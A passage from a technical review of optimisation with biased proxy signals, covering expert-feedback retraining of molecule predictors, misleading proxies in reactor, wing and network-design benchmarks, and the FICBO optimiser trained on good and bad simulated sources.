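Agreement between the forests did not guarantee sensible molecules. Even in the adjusted settings, one generator produced structures with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds, which Langevin and colleagues describe as highly unlike drugs. A control model can reveal errors peculiar to the optimised model, but models fitted to similar data also share errors. To find the shared errors, a chemist needs true measurements or knowledge from outside the dataset.

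### Retraining on experts' judgements

One way to supply outside knowledge is to correct the predictor during the search. Nahal, Menke and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, let a generator run for 250 steps, picked some of its high-scoring molecules, and asked an expert to judge them. They added the judgements to the training data, refitted the predictor, and continued the search with the new scores. Because all the judged molecules had high scores, the new data came from the region where the predictor's overestimates accumulate.

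Nahal and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the first, the goal was a value between 2 and 4 on penalised logP, a scale that combines how readily a molecule dissolves in fat with how easy it is to make. A formula supplied the true values. They fitted a random forest to 250 molecules, and its predictions for 600 other ordinary molecules had a correlation of 0.72 with the true values. In the second, the goal was activity against DRD2, a dopamine receptor. The training set had 240 molecules, 62 of them active, built on only two basic structures. They used another predictive model as the "oracle" for this task, so the DRD2 results show agreement with that model, not with laboratory measurements.

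Most of the experiments used simulated experts, who reported the true value plus random noise. There were four rounds, each with five batches of ten molecules, or 200 judgements in all. The table gives the predictor's mean absolute error on the high-scoring molecules after the last round.

| How the molecules for judgement were chosen | Error in penalised logP | Error in DRD2 activity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
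| No judgements | 2.15 | 0.61 |
| At random | 1.91 | 0.15 |
| Highest predicted score | 1.42 | 0.31 |
| Most useful for predicting other high scorers | 1.35 | 0.23 |
| Most uncertain prediction | 1.29 | 0.14 |

Without judgements, the average error in predicted penalised logP was larger than the width of the target range, even though predictions correlated fairly well with true values on ordinary molecules. Judgements reduced the error in both tasks, and reduced it most when the molecules judged were those with the most uncertain predictions. Judging randomly chosen molecules worked almost as well for DRD2 but made little difference for penalised logP.

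The simulated experts' feedback in the first column had noise with a standard deviation of 5, two and a half times the width of the target range. This feedback could still help because its errors were independent and averaged zero, which let the forest smooth out much of the noise. The simulations show much less about experts who share a mistaken belief.

The error dropped sharply after each round of judgements, then rose again before the next as the generator moved into regions that the new data did not cover. For penalised logP, updating every 250 steps worked best, and the error could grow with 500 or 1,000 steps between updates. The interval made little difference for DRD2.

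Nahal and colleagues compared retraining with simpler remedies. For penalised logP, they got the lowest error by keeping the generator close to the training molecules, but this severely limited the chemistry it could explore. For DRD2, they tried calibrating the predictor before the search by passing its scores through an S-shaped curve to match observed frequencies better, but retraining gave lower errors. This kind of calibration can make the scores less extreme, but it doesn't change their order, so the same molecules still rank highest.

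### Three chemists

Nahal and colleagues then replaced the simulated expert with three chemists, all co-authors. In each of three rounds, each chemist judged 50 molecules, using a slider from 0 to 100% to show how much they agreed with the predicted DRD2 activity. Judgements near 50% counted for less in the refitting. The generator also had to keep the molecules drug-like and avoid activity against a protein linked to heart problems. The table shows the average scores of the 500 best molecules from each run.

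| Source of judgements | Predicted activity | Oracle activity | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Chemist 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Chemist 2 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Chemist 3 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

The predictor became more accurate with all three chemists, but the molecules became clearly more active only with Chemist 3. With the other two, the error fell mainly because the predictions became less optimistic. Such predictions help someone decide whether to pay for a laboratory test, but they do not by themselves lead the search to better molecules.

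The first two chemists had misunderstood the task. The on-screen question was how much they would "prioritize" a molecule, and Chemist 1 favoured molecules that looked stable and easy to make. The molecules in that run did become easier to make, so the predictor had learned the chemist's preference along with any information about activity. Nahal and colleagues reworded the question for Chemist 3, who also had more experience in medicinal chemistry and judged new molecules against known active ones. With one chemist per condition, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the wording and how much from the expertise. An expert who answers a different question adds a new systematic bias to the predictor, and collecting more judgements of the same kind would reinforce it.

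### Work since 2025

More recent studies have replaced opinions with calculations that are closer to the true objective. Antoniuk, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning Enables Generation of Molecules that Advance the Known Pareto Front*, repeatedly retrained their predictor on new quantum-chemical simulations of the generated molecules. In their comparison, only this closed loop produced molecules with properties beyond the range of the original data. It also improved classification accuracy by 79% on molecules unlike the original ones. When they also used the new stability data to guide the generator, the share of stable molecules was 3.5 times that of the next-best model. The furthest molecules were 0.44 standard deviations outside the original range, so even with retraining, the search went only moderately beyond the original data.

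Retraining needs new labels, and many projects can't afford enough of them. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a perspective on generative drug design, recommends combining retraining with checks by unrelated methods and with searches that take the predictor's uncertainty into account. It gives the example of docking scores, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein. A generator can raise such a score by attaching long, flexible carbon chains that touch more of the protein, but these chains make the molecule harder to produce and less able to cross membranes.

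The same problem occurs in materials science. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) describes a generator rewarded for producing crystals more stable than known materials made of the same elements. The reward had no upper limit and was unreliable where there were few known materials for comparison. The generator learned to raise its reward by producing single-element crystals, which were no better as materials. In response, the researchers withheld the reward where reference data were sparse and penalised all single-element crystals.

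With one version of the reward, the share of generated crystals that were new, distinct and close to stable rose from 13.4% to 39.3%. But the benchmark used the same reference data as the reward and one of the same models of atomic forces, so the two could share errors. The paper warns about this and adds a check with density functional theory, a slower quantum-mechanical calculation that none of the rewards used.

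## Reaction conversion, wing lift and small image tests as stand-ins for the goal

The fitted predictors in the previous section estimated the goal, so more data would have improved them. Blumer and colleagues also tested three signals that measure something related to the goal instead of the goal itself: the share of a raw material that a reaction uses up, the lift of a wing, and the accuracy of a neural network on an easier set of images. Each can favour the wrong design even when measured perfectly, so more data cannot correct it.

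### Conversion in a two-step reaction

Suppose the chemist wants to make a substance B from a raw material A, but B then turns into an unwanted by-product C:

A → B → C

The true objective is the yield, here the amount of B at the end divided by the amount of A at the start. The proxy is the conversion, the share of A that has reacted, which chemical engineers routinely measure.

The chemist chooses a temperature T between 300 and 600 kelvin (27 to 327 °C) and a time t between 0.01 and 2 for which the mixture stays in the reactor. Blumer and colleagues give no unit for the time. Each of the two steps has a rate constant, which rises with temperature:

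k₁ = 10¹⁰ · exp(−60,000 / RT)

k₂ = 10¹³ · exp(−80,000 / RT)

R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, and the numbers 60,000 and 80,000 are activation energies in joules per mole. If the reactor starts with one unit of A, e^(−k₁t) of it is left after time t. B forms at a rate of k₁ times the remaining A and disappears at a rate of k₂ times the B present. Solving these equations gives

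conversion = 1 − e^(−k₁t)

yield = k₁ / (k₂ − k₁) · (e^(−k₁t) − e^(−k₂t))

The table works out four settings. The first is close to the best in the whole search range.

| Temperature | Time | k₁ | k₂ | Conversion | Yield of B | By-product C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 308 K | 2 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 310 K | 1.9 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 350 K | 0.09 | 11.1 | 11.5 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
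| 350 K | 2 | 11.1 | 11.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

All the A that has reacted is now either B or C, so the conversion exceeds the yield by the amount of C, the by-product. At 310 K and time 1.9 this error in the signal is 0.24, and the conversion is still a fair guide to the yield. At 350 K and time 2 almost everything has turned into C, so the conversion is as high as it can be, but the yield is about four billionths.

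Heat makes the problem worse because the second step has the higher activation energy, so its rate rises faster with temperature. At 310 K the second step runs at 0.43 times the rate of the first. The two rates are about equal at 350 K, and at 600 K the second step is 18 times as fast.

Conversion always rises with reaction time and temperature. Over about 93% of the search range, waiting longer lowers the yield because the amount of B has already peaked. Extra heat lowers the yield over about the same share of the range. Conversion and yield rise together only in a narrow region of low temperatures and, at somewhat higher temperatures, short times.

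The high scores are also nearly identical. Conversion exceeds 99.9% over about 84% of the range, where the yield never exceeds about 2%. If 300 candidates are spread evenly over the range, about 250 lie in this region, and for about 220 of those the conversion is so close to 1 that double-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. A chemist who tests candidates in order of conversion would use all 30 tests on this tied group and find practically no B.

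The same signal would be very useful to a chemist who read it differently. The 50 or so candidates with a conversion below 99.9% include all the good ones. Thirty random tests among them would find the best candidate about 63% of the time, compared with 10% for thirty in the whole pool. At a fixed temperature, the yield depends only on the conversion and peaks at an intermediate conversion, 77% at 310 K and 63% at 350 K. An optimiser that takes the conversion as an input could in principle learn this from its test results. Greedy following and reweighting can't, because both always favour the higher score.

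The signal's small scale partly protected reweighting from being misled here. Blumer and colleagues used the conversion unscaled, so it varies only between 0 and 1. By their formula, a fully converted candidate gets at most 1.7 times the weight of one with the ideal conversion of 74% at the first test, and about 1.05 times by the tenth. The same signal on a wider scale would have pulled the search harder in the wrong direction.

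Blumer and colleagues plot the reactor results but do not tabulate them. They report that the additive version of learned trust was more robust than the mixture version, the reverse of their order on the 13 test functions. A method's ranking on one set of biased signals therefore does not reliably predict its ranking on another.

### Lift with and without drag

The next two tasks concern the cross-section of a wing. A wing section produces lift, which holds the aircraft up, and drag, which slows it down. The true objective is the ratio of lift to drag, a common measure of efficiency. For a whole glider in still air, this ratio equals the number of metres it travels forward for each metre of height it loses.

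The search has three inputs. The angle of attack, between the wing section and the oncoming air, runs from −2 to 15 degrees. The thickness runs from 8% to 20% of the chord (the distance from the front edge to the back edge), and the camber, or curvature, runs from 0% to 6%. Blumer and colleagues round thickness and camber to whole percentages, which gives 13 × 7 = 91 possible shapes, each of which can be set at any angle.

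No wind tunnel was involved. The "expensive" test is a large version of NeuralFoil, a neural network trained on about one million runs of XFOIL, a program that simulates the air flow around wing sections. The two tasks use the same objective and differ only in the signal:

- In "Airfoil Small", the signal is the lift-to-drag ratio according to a smaller and less accurate NeuralFoil model.
- In "Airfoil Lift", the signal is the lift alone, according to the large model.

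The table gives the mean cumulative regret over 100 runs, on the same scale as before.

| Use of the signal | Signal: ratio from a smaller model | Signal: lift alone |
|---|---|---|
| Learned trust (mixture) | 0.020 | 3.6 |
| Learned trust (additive) | 0.014 | 4.3 |
| Reweighting, expected improvement | 0.097 | 7.8 |
| Reweighting, upper confidence bound | 0.113 | 8.2 |
| Followed greedily | 0.020 | 24.2 |
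| Random search | 12.7 | 12.7 |

When the smaller model provides the signal, greedy following has a total regret of 0.02, which means it usually finds the best candidate, or one nearly as good, with its first test. Learned trust does equally well. Reweighting is a little slower because it mixes the signal with the predictions of a model fitted to only one result, but the difference would hardly matter to an engineer.

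Greedily following lift as the signal does about twice as badly as random search. Averaged over the search, 81% of the initial gap to the best candidate remained, compared with 42% for random tests. This is the clearest case so far of a signal doing more harm than good, even though lift matters to any aircraft designer.

The failure follows from how air flows over a wing. At small angles, the air follows the upper surface closely and drag is low. Tilting the wing further increases lift, and at first drag grows only slowly. Then the boundary layer, the thin layer of slow air next to the surface, starts to separate from the wing, and drag climbs steeply while lift is still rising. At a still larger angle, the wing stalls and lift falls too.

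The lift-to-drag ratio rises only while lift grows by a larger percentage than drag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a section has a lift coefficient of 1.0 and a drag coefficient of 0.010 at 6 degrees, a ratio of 100. If lift is 1.5 and drag is 0.030 at 13 degrees, lift has risen by half but the ratio has fallen to 50. In the benchmark, the ratio peaks at about 5 to 7 degrees. Between 8 and 10 of the 17 degrees in the search range are above that peak, so over roughly half the range, increasing the angle moves the search further from the best design, even though lift keeps increasing over much of that half.

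Lift is still a sensible guide at the lower angles, where more lift usually means a better ratio. But the highest lift values all occur at angles beyond the optimum, and a greedy searcher tries those first. Lift therefore has much the same fault as the biased signal in the earlier table of ten designs, but for a physical reason.

### Why the pair of wing tasks is informative

Most comparisons between good and bad signals change several things at once. These two tasks have the same objective, inputs and methods, and random search has the same regret in both to three decimal places. The differences between the columns must therefore come from the signal.

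The two signals also have different kinds of error. The smaller NeuralFoil model calculates the true objective, the ratio of lift to drag, slightly inaccurately. The lift signal matches the numerator of that ratio exactly, because it comes from the same large model as the benchmark, but it leaves out the drag. A more accurate lift calculation would therefore not have helped, and the smaller model's less accurate calculation of the full ratio was far better.

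This doesn't show that approximation errors are harmless in general, because the smaller model is a very good approximation, unlike the small decision trees that misled greedy following in the previous section. The two NeuralFoil models also come from the same family, so they may share errors that the benchmark cannot reveal.

Drag is a likely source of such errors. In *Dynamic Control of Explore/Exploit Trade-Off In Bayesian Optimization* (2018), a search maximised the lift-to-drag ratio of similar wing sections as calculated by JavaFoil, another simulation program. The paper notes that JavaFoil's rule-of-thumb treatment of drag can produce unrealistically high ratios. When drag is small, a small error in it changes the ratio a lot. If a program calculates half the real drag for some design, it doubles that design's ratio, and a search for the highest ratio will find such designs.

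With the lift signal, learned trust did much better than reweighting, and the gap is too large to be chance. The standard deviations over the 100 runs are between 2.4 and 2.9 for all four methods, so each mean has a standard error below 0.3. The difference between the two versions of learned trust, with regrets of 3.6 and 4.3, is much less certain. Even the better version did far worse than the 0.02 reached with the well-aligned signal, because recognising the bias used up some of the budget.

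Random search is the only method in the table that ignores the signal, so the figures do not show how well an optimiser would have done without it. On the 13 test functions, the network that ignored the signal scored 8.46 and random search scored 12.2. If the ratio were similar here, reweighting by lift would do only about as well as ignoring the signal, while learned trust would still benefit from it. This is a rough guess, since wing sections may be easier or harder to model than those functions.

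### An easier image task in place of a harder one

The last of the three signals comes from neural architecture search, the automated search for a good neural network design. Testing a design properly means training a network, so researchers often test designs on a small dataset first and hope the best ones will also do well on a harder one. Blumer and colleagues used accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to guide a search for the network with the highest accuracy on ImageNet16-120, which has 120 classes and images of 16 by 16 pixels.

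They took the accuracies from *NAS-Bench-201* (2020), a benchmark designed to make search algorithms comparable by giving them all the same set of networks. Every network in it repeats a small building block, called a cell, inside a fixed outer structure. A cell has six connections, and each one gets one of five operations:

- no connection at all
- a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged
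- a 1×1 convolution, which recombines the features at each image position
- a 3×3 convolution, which looks for patterns in small patches
- 3×3 average pooling, which blurs small patches

This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, all trained in advance, so a "test" only requires looking up a number. Blumer and colleagues fixed three of the six connections to operations known to work well (two 3×3 convolutions and a skip connection). The other three can vary, which leaves 5³ = 125 networks. One provides the initial observation and another is set aside, so the optimiser chooses from 123. Thirty tests cover 24% of these, so random search would find the best network 24% of the time.

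Broadly the same features make a network good on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120. *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?* (Lopes, Degardin and Alexandre, 2023) analysed all 15,625 cells and found that 3×3 convolutions gave the highest average accuracy in every position on every dataset. Convolutions also make up 75% of the operations in the ten best cells for CIFAR-10 and 77% in the ten best for ImageNet16-120. A search that learned only this from CIFAR-10 would avoid most of the poor networks.

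*NATS-Bench* (2020), a later benchmark that includes the same cells, reports that networks rank in a generally consistent order across the datasets, but that the rank correlation falls sharply when only the best networks are compared. Kendall's rank correlation, the measure used, counts how many pairs of networks two rankings put in the same order and how many they put in opposite orders. Among the 125 networks, too, the best one for CIFAR-10 is not the best for ImageNet16-120.

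Blumer and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the tasks. Even light networks come close to the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10, so extra capacity helps little there, but networks that lack it do worse on ImageNet16-120. This explanation fits the finding by Lopes and colleagues that accuracies cluster towards the upper end on all the datasets, and more so on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet16-120.

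When scores are this close together, chance also affects their order. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the measured accuracy of a network that is right 94% of the time has a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points. Networks tested on the same images share some of this error, but a difference of a tenth of a point is still weak evidence that one is better. The same is true of chance on ImageNet16-120, so part of the disagreement at the top would remain even if the true ranking of designs were identical on both tasks.

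Fixing three good connections probably made the signal weaker than it would be over all 15,625 cells. Lopes and colleagues had noted that most of the best cells have convolutions in two particular positions and a skip connection in a third, and suggested that a search could fix these and still do very well. Blumer and colleagues made a similar choice, which removes many poor networks that both datasets would have ranked low. The datasets agree most on these networks. Selection reduced the correlation between signal and goal in much the same way in the example with 1,000 candidates.

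Even so, CIFAR-10 accuracy harms the search far less than conversion or lift does. A searcher with 30 tests needs CIFAR-10 only to place the best network in the top quarter, not to identify it. Blumer and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 accuracy transfers usefully but does not rank the best networks correctly. They plot their results as curves but list no regret figures, so the size of the benefit can't be compared with that in the wing tasks.

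### How long the optimiser agrees with the source

Regret measures how well a search went but not how much it relied on the signal, so Blumer and colleagues measured the agreement between the optimiser and the source at every step. They counted how many candidates were in both the five that learned trust rated highest and the five with the highest signal values. Two random lists of five from a pool of 300 would overlap by less than 2% on average.

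| Task | Signal | Overlap during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Airfoil Small | Lift-to-drag ratio from a smaller model | Stays close to 100% |
| Network design | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Declines over time, at different rates in the two versions |
| Airfoil Lift | Lift alone | Clearly above zero at first, then collapses within a few tests |
| Reactor | Conversion | Near zero almost from the start |

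The two wing tasks give the most convincing evidence that the optimiser adjusts how much it relies on the signal. It starts each search with only one true result, so its early agreement with the smaller model almost certainly comes from the signal. In the lift task, that agreement disappears once a few true results contradict the signal. Reweighting can't adjust in this way because its schedule is fixed.

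High agreement late in a search is weaker evidence that the signal influenced the optimiser, because the overlap measures only whether the optimiser and the source rank the same designs highly. By then, an optimiser that had never seen the signal might have learned which wing sections are good, and it would rank many of the same candidates highly as an accurate source would.

The near-zero overlap in the reactor result is weak evidence for Blumer and colleagues' view that the optimiser largely avoids the conversion signal. About 220 candidates tie at a conversion of 1, so the source's "top five" are an arbitrary selection from that group. An optimiser that followed the signal completely, and took all its picks from the same group, would usually share none of them with the list. A better test would be the average conversion of the optimiser's picks, which would be close to 1 if it followed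 the signal and about 0.74 if it had found the best region.

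## Training an optimiser in advance on good and bad sources

The optimiser that stopped relying on lift within a few tests had no wing sections in its training data. Blumer and colleagues had trained it on about 40 million simulated searches, each with an invented objective and an invented source, and many of the sources were misleading. The method is called FICBO, short for feedback-informed in-context black-box optimisation. "In-context" means that the network's internal settings stay fixed after training. The network can change how much it relies on a source during a real search only because each test result is added to its input.

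### Inside the network

FICBO's architecture follows *ALINE* (2025), an earlier network that chooses measurements and draws conclusions from them. FICBO is small by current standards. It converts each design's inputs into 16 numbers and its signal into another 16, joined in one list. If the searcher has already tested the design, the network adds an encoding of the result to the list. Three transformer layers then update each list using information from the others.

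Each candidate's list draws on all the tested designs and the other untested candidates, so the network can use the overall pattern of the signals, such as whether a score is by far the highest in the pool or tied with many others.

The network has two outputs:

- The first is a probability for each untested candidate. In training, the network picks the next test at random according to these probabilities, and in a real search it takes the most probable candidate.
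- The second is a prediction of each candidate's true value, in the form of a mixture of ten normal distributions. A mixture can express that a design is probably either very good or poor, which a single bell curve can't.

The method's advantage seems to come mostly from its predictions. With the one-input expert, reweighting the upper confidence bound by the signal, using predictions from a network that had never received signals, gave a regret of 4.97. When Blumer and colleagues applied the same rule to predictions from FICBO's mixture version, the regret fell to 2.66. Letting FICBO choose the tests itself lowered it only slightly more, to 2.55.

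### Sources that see different inputs

In the additive family of simulated sources, the objective is a weighted sum of two random functions drawn from Gaussian processes:

f = [(1 − w) · f₁ + w · f₂] / √((1 − w)² + w²)

Only the optimiser has access to the inputs of f₁. The source has access to the inputs of f₂, one of which may also be visible to the optimiser. Before any distortion, the signal equals f₂, so it measures the source's part of the problem exactly and leaves out the rest. The source is like a technician who can judge the raw material but doesn't know the reactor temperature.

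The weight w sets how much the source's part matters. Blumer and colleagues draw it evenly between 0.25 and 1 for each search and do not give it to the network. The denominator stops the spread of the results from revealing it. If f₁ and f₂ vary equally, the correlation between the undistorted signal and the objective is

r = w / √((1 − w)² + w²)

The correlation is 0.32 at w = 0.25, 0.71 at w = 0.5 and 0.95 at w = 0.75. Half of the simulated sources have a correlation above 0.86, so most of them start out quite good.

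The additive family then adds a step that simulates a predictor trained on too little data. For optimisers with two or three inputs, the source gets its own set of 30 to 300 points, three quarters of them in a few random clusters. A model fitted to these points supplies the signal, which tends to be accurate near the clusters and unreliable elsewhere.

### Sources that weigh things wrongly

In the mixture family, the source has access to everything that matters but misjudges its importance. The objective is the sum of three hidden factors, each a random function of all the inputs:

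f = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃) / √3

There are also up to five decoys, which are similar functions with no effect on the objective. The signal is a weighted sum of factors and decoys:

g = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a_K z_K

K is the total number of factors and decoys. The weights are never negative, and their squares add up to 1. The source always includes the first factor, and includes each of the other factors and decoys with a probability of 80%. The weights of those it includes are random and usually unequal.

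Suppose the source uses two real factors and one decoy, in the proportions 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. After rescaling, the weights are 0.81, 0.32 and 0.49. If all the factors vary equally, the correlation with the objective is (0.81 + 0.32) / √3, or 0.66. With proportions of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the correlation is only 0.14, because most of the weight is on the decoy. A chemist who judges recipes mainly by the colour of the mixture, when colour has nothing to do with yield, would be a source like this.

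Blumer and colleagues also trained a network on both families together. Its regret with the one-input expert was 2.86, between the regrets of the networks trained on each family separately, so training on more kinds of source did not combine the strengths of the two.

### Adding distortions

Next, the simulation applies the distortions introduced earlier. It applies those in the additive family before the source fits its model, so the model learns from distorted data. The sizes below are on a scale where the test objectives have a standard deviation of 1.

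| Distortion | Effect on the signal | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Independent errors with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 | Every mixture search; also used in the additive family |
| Noise away from a centre of knowledge | Errors that grow with distance from one random point, with a standard deviation of up to 1 at the far end | Every mixture search, no additive ones |
| Constant shift | Adds or subtracts up to 0.5 everywhere | 15% of batches |
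| Smooth bias | Adds a random smooth function | 15% of batches |
| Local distortion | Raises or lowers scores by 0.2 to 1 around one or two points | 15% of batches |
| Complete failure | Replaces the signal with an unrelated smooth function | 5% of batches |

A batch is 200 searches that run in parallel with the same types of distortion. The last four types occur independently, so about 58% of batches contain none of them. Blumer and colleagues say they set these values arbitrarily because they lacked the computing power to tune them.

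### Rewarding improvement

After each simulated test, the network receives a reward equal to the improvement over the best result so far, or zero if there is no improvement:

reward = max(new result − best earlier result, 0)

The chemist who starts with a yield of 5 and then gets 6, 4, 9 and 7 receives rewards of 1, 0, 3 and 0. Training credits each choice with its own reward plus all later ones, discounted by 2% for each step of delay. The first test gets 1 + 0.98² × 3 = 3.88. The second test lowered the yield to 4, but it still gets 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 because a big improvement followed. A disappointing test can therefore count as a good choice if it tends to lead to better ones, for example by exposing a bad source.

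The training program compares this credit with the average for the same step across the batch, then makes choices with above-average credit more probable and the others less probable. Following or ignoring the source earns no reward in itself, so the network learns to follow it only as far as this helps find better designs.

The second output has its own training target, which is to predict the results of 100 designs that the network never tests. The network scores better the more probability it gives to the actual values. It trains only on these predictions for the first 20,000 of the 200,000 batches. The full training run takes about 70 hours on a single graphics processor.

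A network gets the best possible prediction score, on average, if it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, with the mix of training tasks as its prior. As a simplified example, suppose that 95% of sources have a correlation of 0.7 with the objective and 5% are unrelated to it. The chemist tests a recipe whose signal is 2 standard deviations above average, and the result is exactly average. This result is 4.9 times as likely with an unrelated source as with a good one. If further tests of similarly high-scoring recipes give the same result, the probability that the source is unrelated rises quickly.

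| Disappointing results | Starting from 5% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 83% | 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 96% | 0% |
| 3 | 86% | 99% | 0% |

FICBO doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly and only approximates the ideal. But the table shows why the training sources matter so much. They determine how many bad results it takes before the optimiser stops relying on a source, and if they give a type of failure a prior probability of zero, its probability stays at zero regardless of the results.

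### A search that contradicts its source

Blumer and colleagues plotted one five-test search by the mixture version on the Forrester function, a standard test function of one input x between 0 and 1. The signal was the function's usual low-fidelity version, which is half the true value plus a linear term that favours low values of x. This term moves the signal's maximum to x = 0.09, while the true optimum is at x = 0.76.

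The network's predictions partly matched the source at first, then changed as results came in. The table uses the function's formula to show how such a search could go. The order of the tests is invented, and the signal leaves out a constant that does not affect the ranking.

| Test | x | Signal | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
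| 3 | 0.74 | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 0.80 | −0.5 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

The first test is where the source's signal is highest, and its result improves on the starting value, so the signal still looks useful. In the second test, the signal is less than half as high but the result is only slightly worse, which suggests that the signal overstates differences. The third test is at a minor peak of the signal, far from the first two. The signal there is almost 4 points lower than in the first test, but the result is more than 5 points higher.

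An optimiser that still followed the signal's ranking would now go back to low values of x, because about 43% of the range has a higher signal than any design near the true optimum. Following the signal greedily would use all 30 tests at low x and end with a value of about 1. The last two tests in the table instead stay close to the good result.

Discarding this signal completely would still be a mistake, because its minor peak is close to the true optimum and the signal would be a perfect guide without the slope. The smooth bias in the training tasks gives the network practice with errors of this sort. We can't judge from one plotted search how well the network uses such signals.

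### What happens without bad sources in training

To find out which parts of the training mattered, Blumer and colleagues retrained the network without some of them. They ran each version on the two wing tasks, where the signal is either a good estimate of the lift-to-drag ratio or the lift alone. The table gives the cumulative regret.

| Simulated sources in training | Good estimate of the ratio | Lift alone |
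|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.020 | 3.6 |
| Mixture, no distortions | 0.029 | 10.4 |
| Additive | 0.014 | 4.3 |
| Additive, no distortions | 0.014 | 5.0 |
| Additive, no fitted source model | 0.038 | 5.2 |
| Additive, no fitted source model, no distortions | 0.032 | 7.0 |
| Full objective as the signal, with distortions | 0.021 | 24.6 |

With the good signal, every version is close to perfect, so training on bad sources did almost no harm. With lift alone, the versions differ greatly. Without distortions, the mixture version's regret almost triples to 10.4, which is worse than simple reweighting (about 8) and not far from random search (12.7).

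The additive version loses much less without distortions, probably because the fitted source model still introduces errors. When that model is also removed, the regret reaches 7.0. Removing only the complete failures or only the constant shifts made little difference, and Blumer and colleagues conclude that the variety of errors matters more than any single type. Each figure comes from 100 repetitions that vary the test problem but use the same trained network, so it is unclear how much a second training run would change the smaller gaps.

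In the last row, the simulated source knows the whole objective, including the part that depends on inputs the optimiser can't see. An optimiser trained on such sources does as badly with lift as greedy following, which has a regret of 24.2. It keeps choosing high-lift designs even though its own results show they are poor.

Training had still exposed this optimiser to all the distortions, including complete failures in about one batch in twenty. These were not enough to prepare it for lift, which is one component of the objective, rather than the full objective with an error added or an unrelated function. The training included no sources that measure only one component. Such sources are common in both standard families.

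The choice of training sources is therefore a form of prior knowledge, and an optimiser trained on reliable sources will treat an unreliable one as reliable. *A Bayesian Approach to (Online) Transfer Learning* (2021) proves a similar result for a forecaster that uses data from one problem to predict another. If the forecaster's prior assumes the wrong link between the two problems, the regret, here the extra prediction error, can grow in proportion to the number of predictions. Without the source data, it grows only with the logarithm of that number. More data from the second problem does not correct this, because the prior excludes the correct explanation.

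### Changing the share of bad sources

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) later varied the training mix more gradually in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*. They trained a network called IMBUE, which chooses experiments to estimate unknown quantities, not to find the best design. Samuel Kaski co-authored both this paper and the FICBO paper, so the two are not fully independent.

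IMBUE can use records of earlier experiments. In training, 70% of these records came from cases similar to the current one and 30% from unrelated cases. Zhao and colleagues also added a filter that compares each record with the results so far, rates its relevance from 0 to 1, and discards it if the rating is below 0.5. They trained the filter on the simulations, where each record's relevance is known.

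In one test, the network had to infer a simulated shopper's preferences from ten comparisons between baskets of goods. Zhao and colleagues started with *ALINE*, which had no training with such records, and added one component at a time. The table shows the estimated information gained (higher is better). The complete network scored 13.46 without any records.

| Network | Five relevant records | Five unrelated records |
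|---|---|---|
| *ALINE*, given records only at test time | 13.07 | 10.16 |
| Trained on the 70/30 mix | 13.52 | 12.23 |
| Also condenses each record into a single unit | 13.99 | 12.97 |
| Also filters records (complete IMBUE) | 13.93 | 13.14 |

Training on a mix of good and bad sources accounts for about 70% of the improvement with unrelated records. The filter for detecting bad sources contributes less, adding 0.17, which is about the size of the statistical uncertainty.

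In a second task, the outside information was a user's belief about the answer, and Zhao and colleagues trained networks with beliefs that were accurate 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Training with a higher share of accurate beliefs improved the results when the user's belief was accurate and worsened them when it was wrong. The effect is the same as in the wing tasks, but the trade-off is visible here. Someone who trains such an optimiser must decide how often to expect bad advice, and results suffer if that estimate is too high or too low.

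The filter also needs several experiments to screen out unrelated records. After two, it gave them an average rating of 0.48, barely below the cut-off, so many must have passed. After ten, the average was 0.25. Records that were right about some quantities and systematically wrong about others still averaged 0.62 after ten experiments. The network mostly kept them, and its score of 13.23 was slightly lower than with no records.

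*Robust Multi-task Modeling for Bayesian Optimization via In-Context Learning* describes another pretrained model, which predicts an objective from data on related tasks, and reports that unrelated tasks do it little harm. There thus seem to be several ways to make a model robust to irrelevant information, but partly correct information with a systematic error is harder to handle.

### Where the training does not reach

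Apart from the Forrester illustration, Blumer and colleagues tested FICBO only on problems where the optimiser is given two or three inputs. Each number of inputs needs its own network. Many chemical problems have more inputs, and it is an open question whether a network could still distinguish good sources from bad ones using 30 results when those results depend on ten inputs.

The method also assumes that the source provides a fixed, freely available signal for every candidate. This suits a fast simulation, but not an expert who would have to rate 300 recipes and might learn from the results. Blumer and colleagues suggest fitting a small model to a limited number of ratings, which would add its own bias.

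The optimiser is also restricted to a fixed list of candidates. In an extra experiment, Blumer and colleagues let it adjust the designs' inputs freely. The final designs were slightly better, but computing time for 100 searches rose from half a second to about 20 seconds, and every adjustment required new signals.

Some differences from the training conditions did no obvious harm. The simulated training searches had 10 to 20 tests, pools of 200 candidates and very little measurement noise, while the real comparisons had 30 tests, 300 candidates and ten times as much noise. An unfamiliar kind of source is riskier. To see which sources were familiar, Blumer and colleagues mapped the sources so that those with similar patterns of error lie close together. The smaller wing model lies near well-aligned simulated sources, and lift and conversion lie further away. A chemist could not draw this map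 before a new search because it requires the true values.

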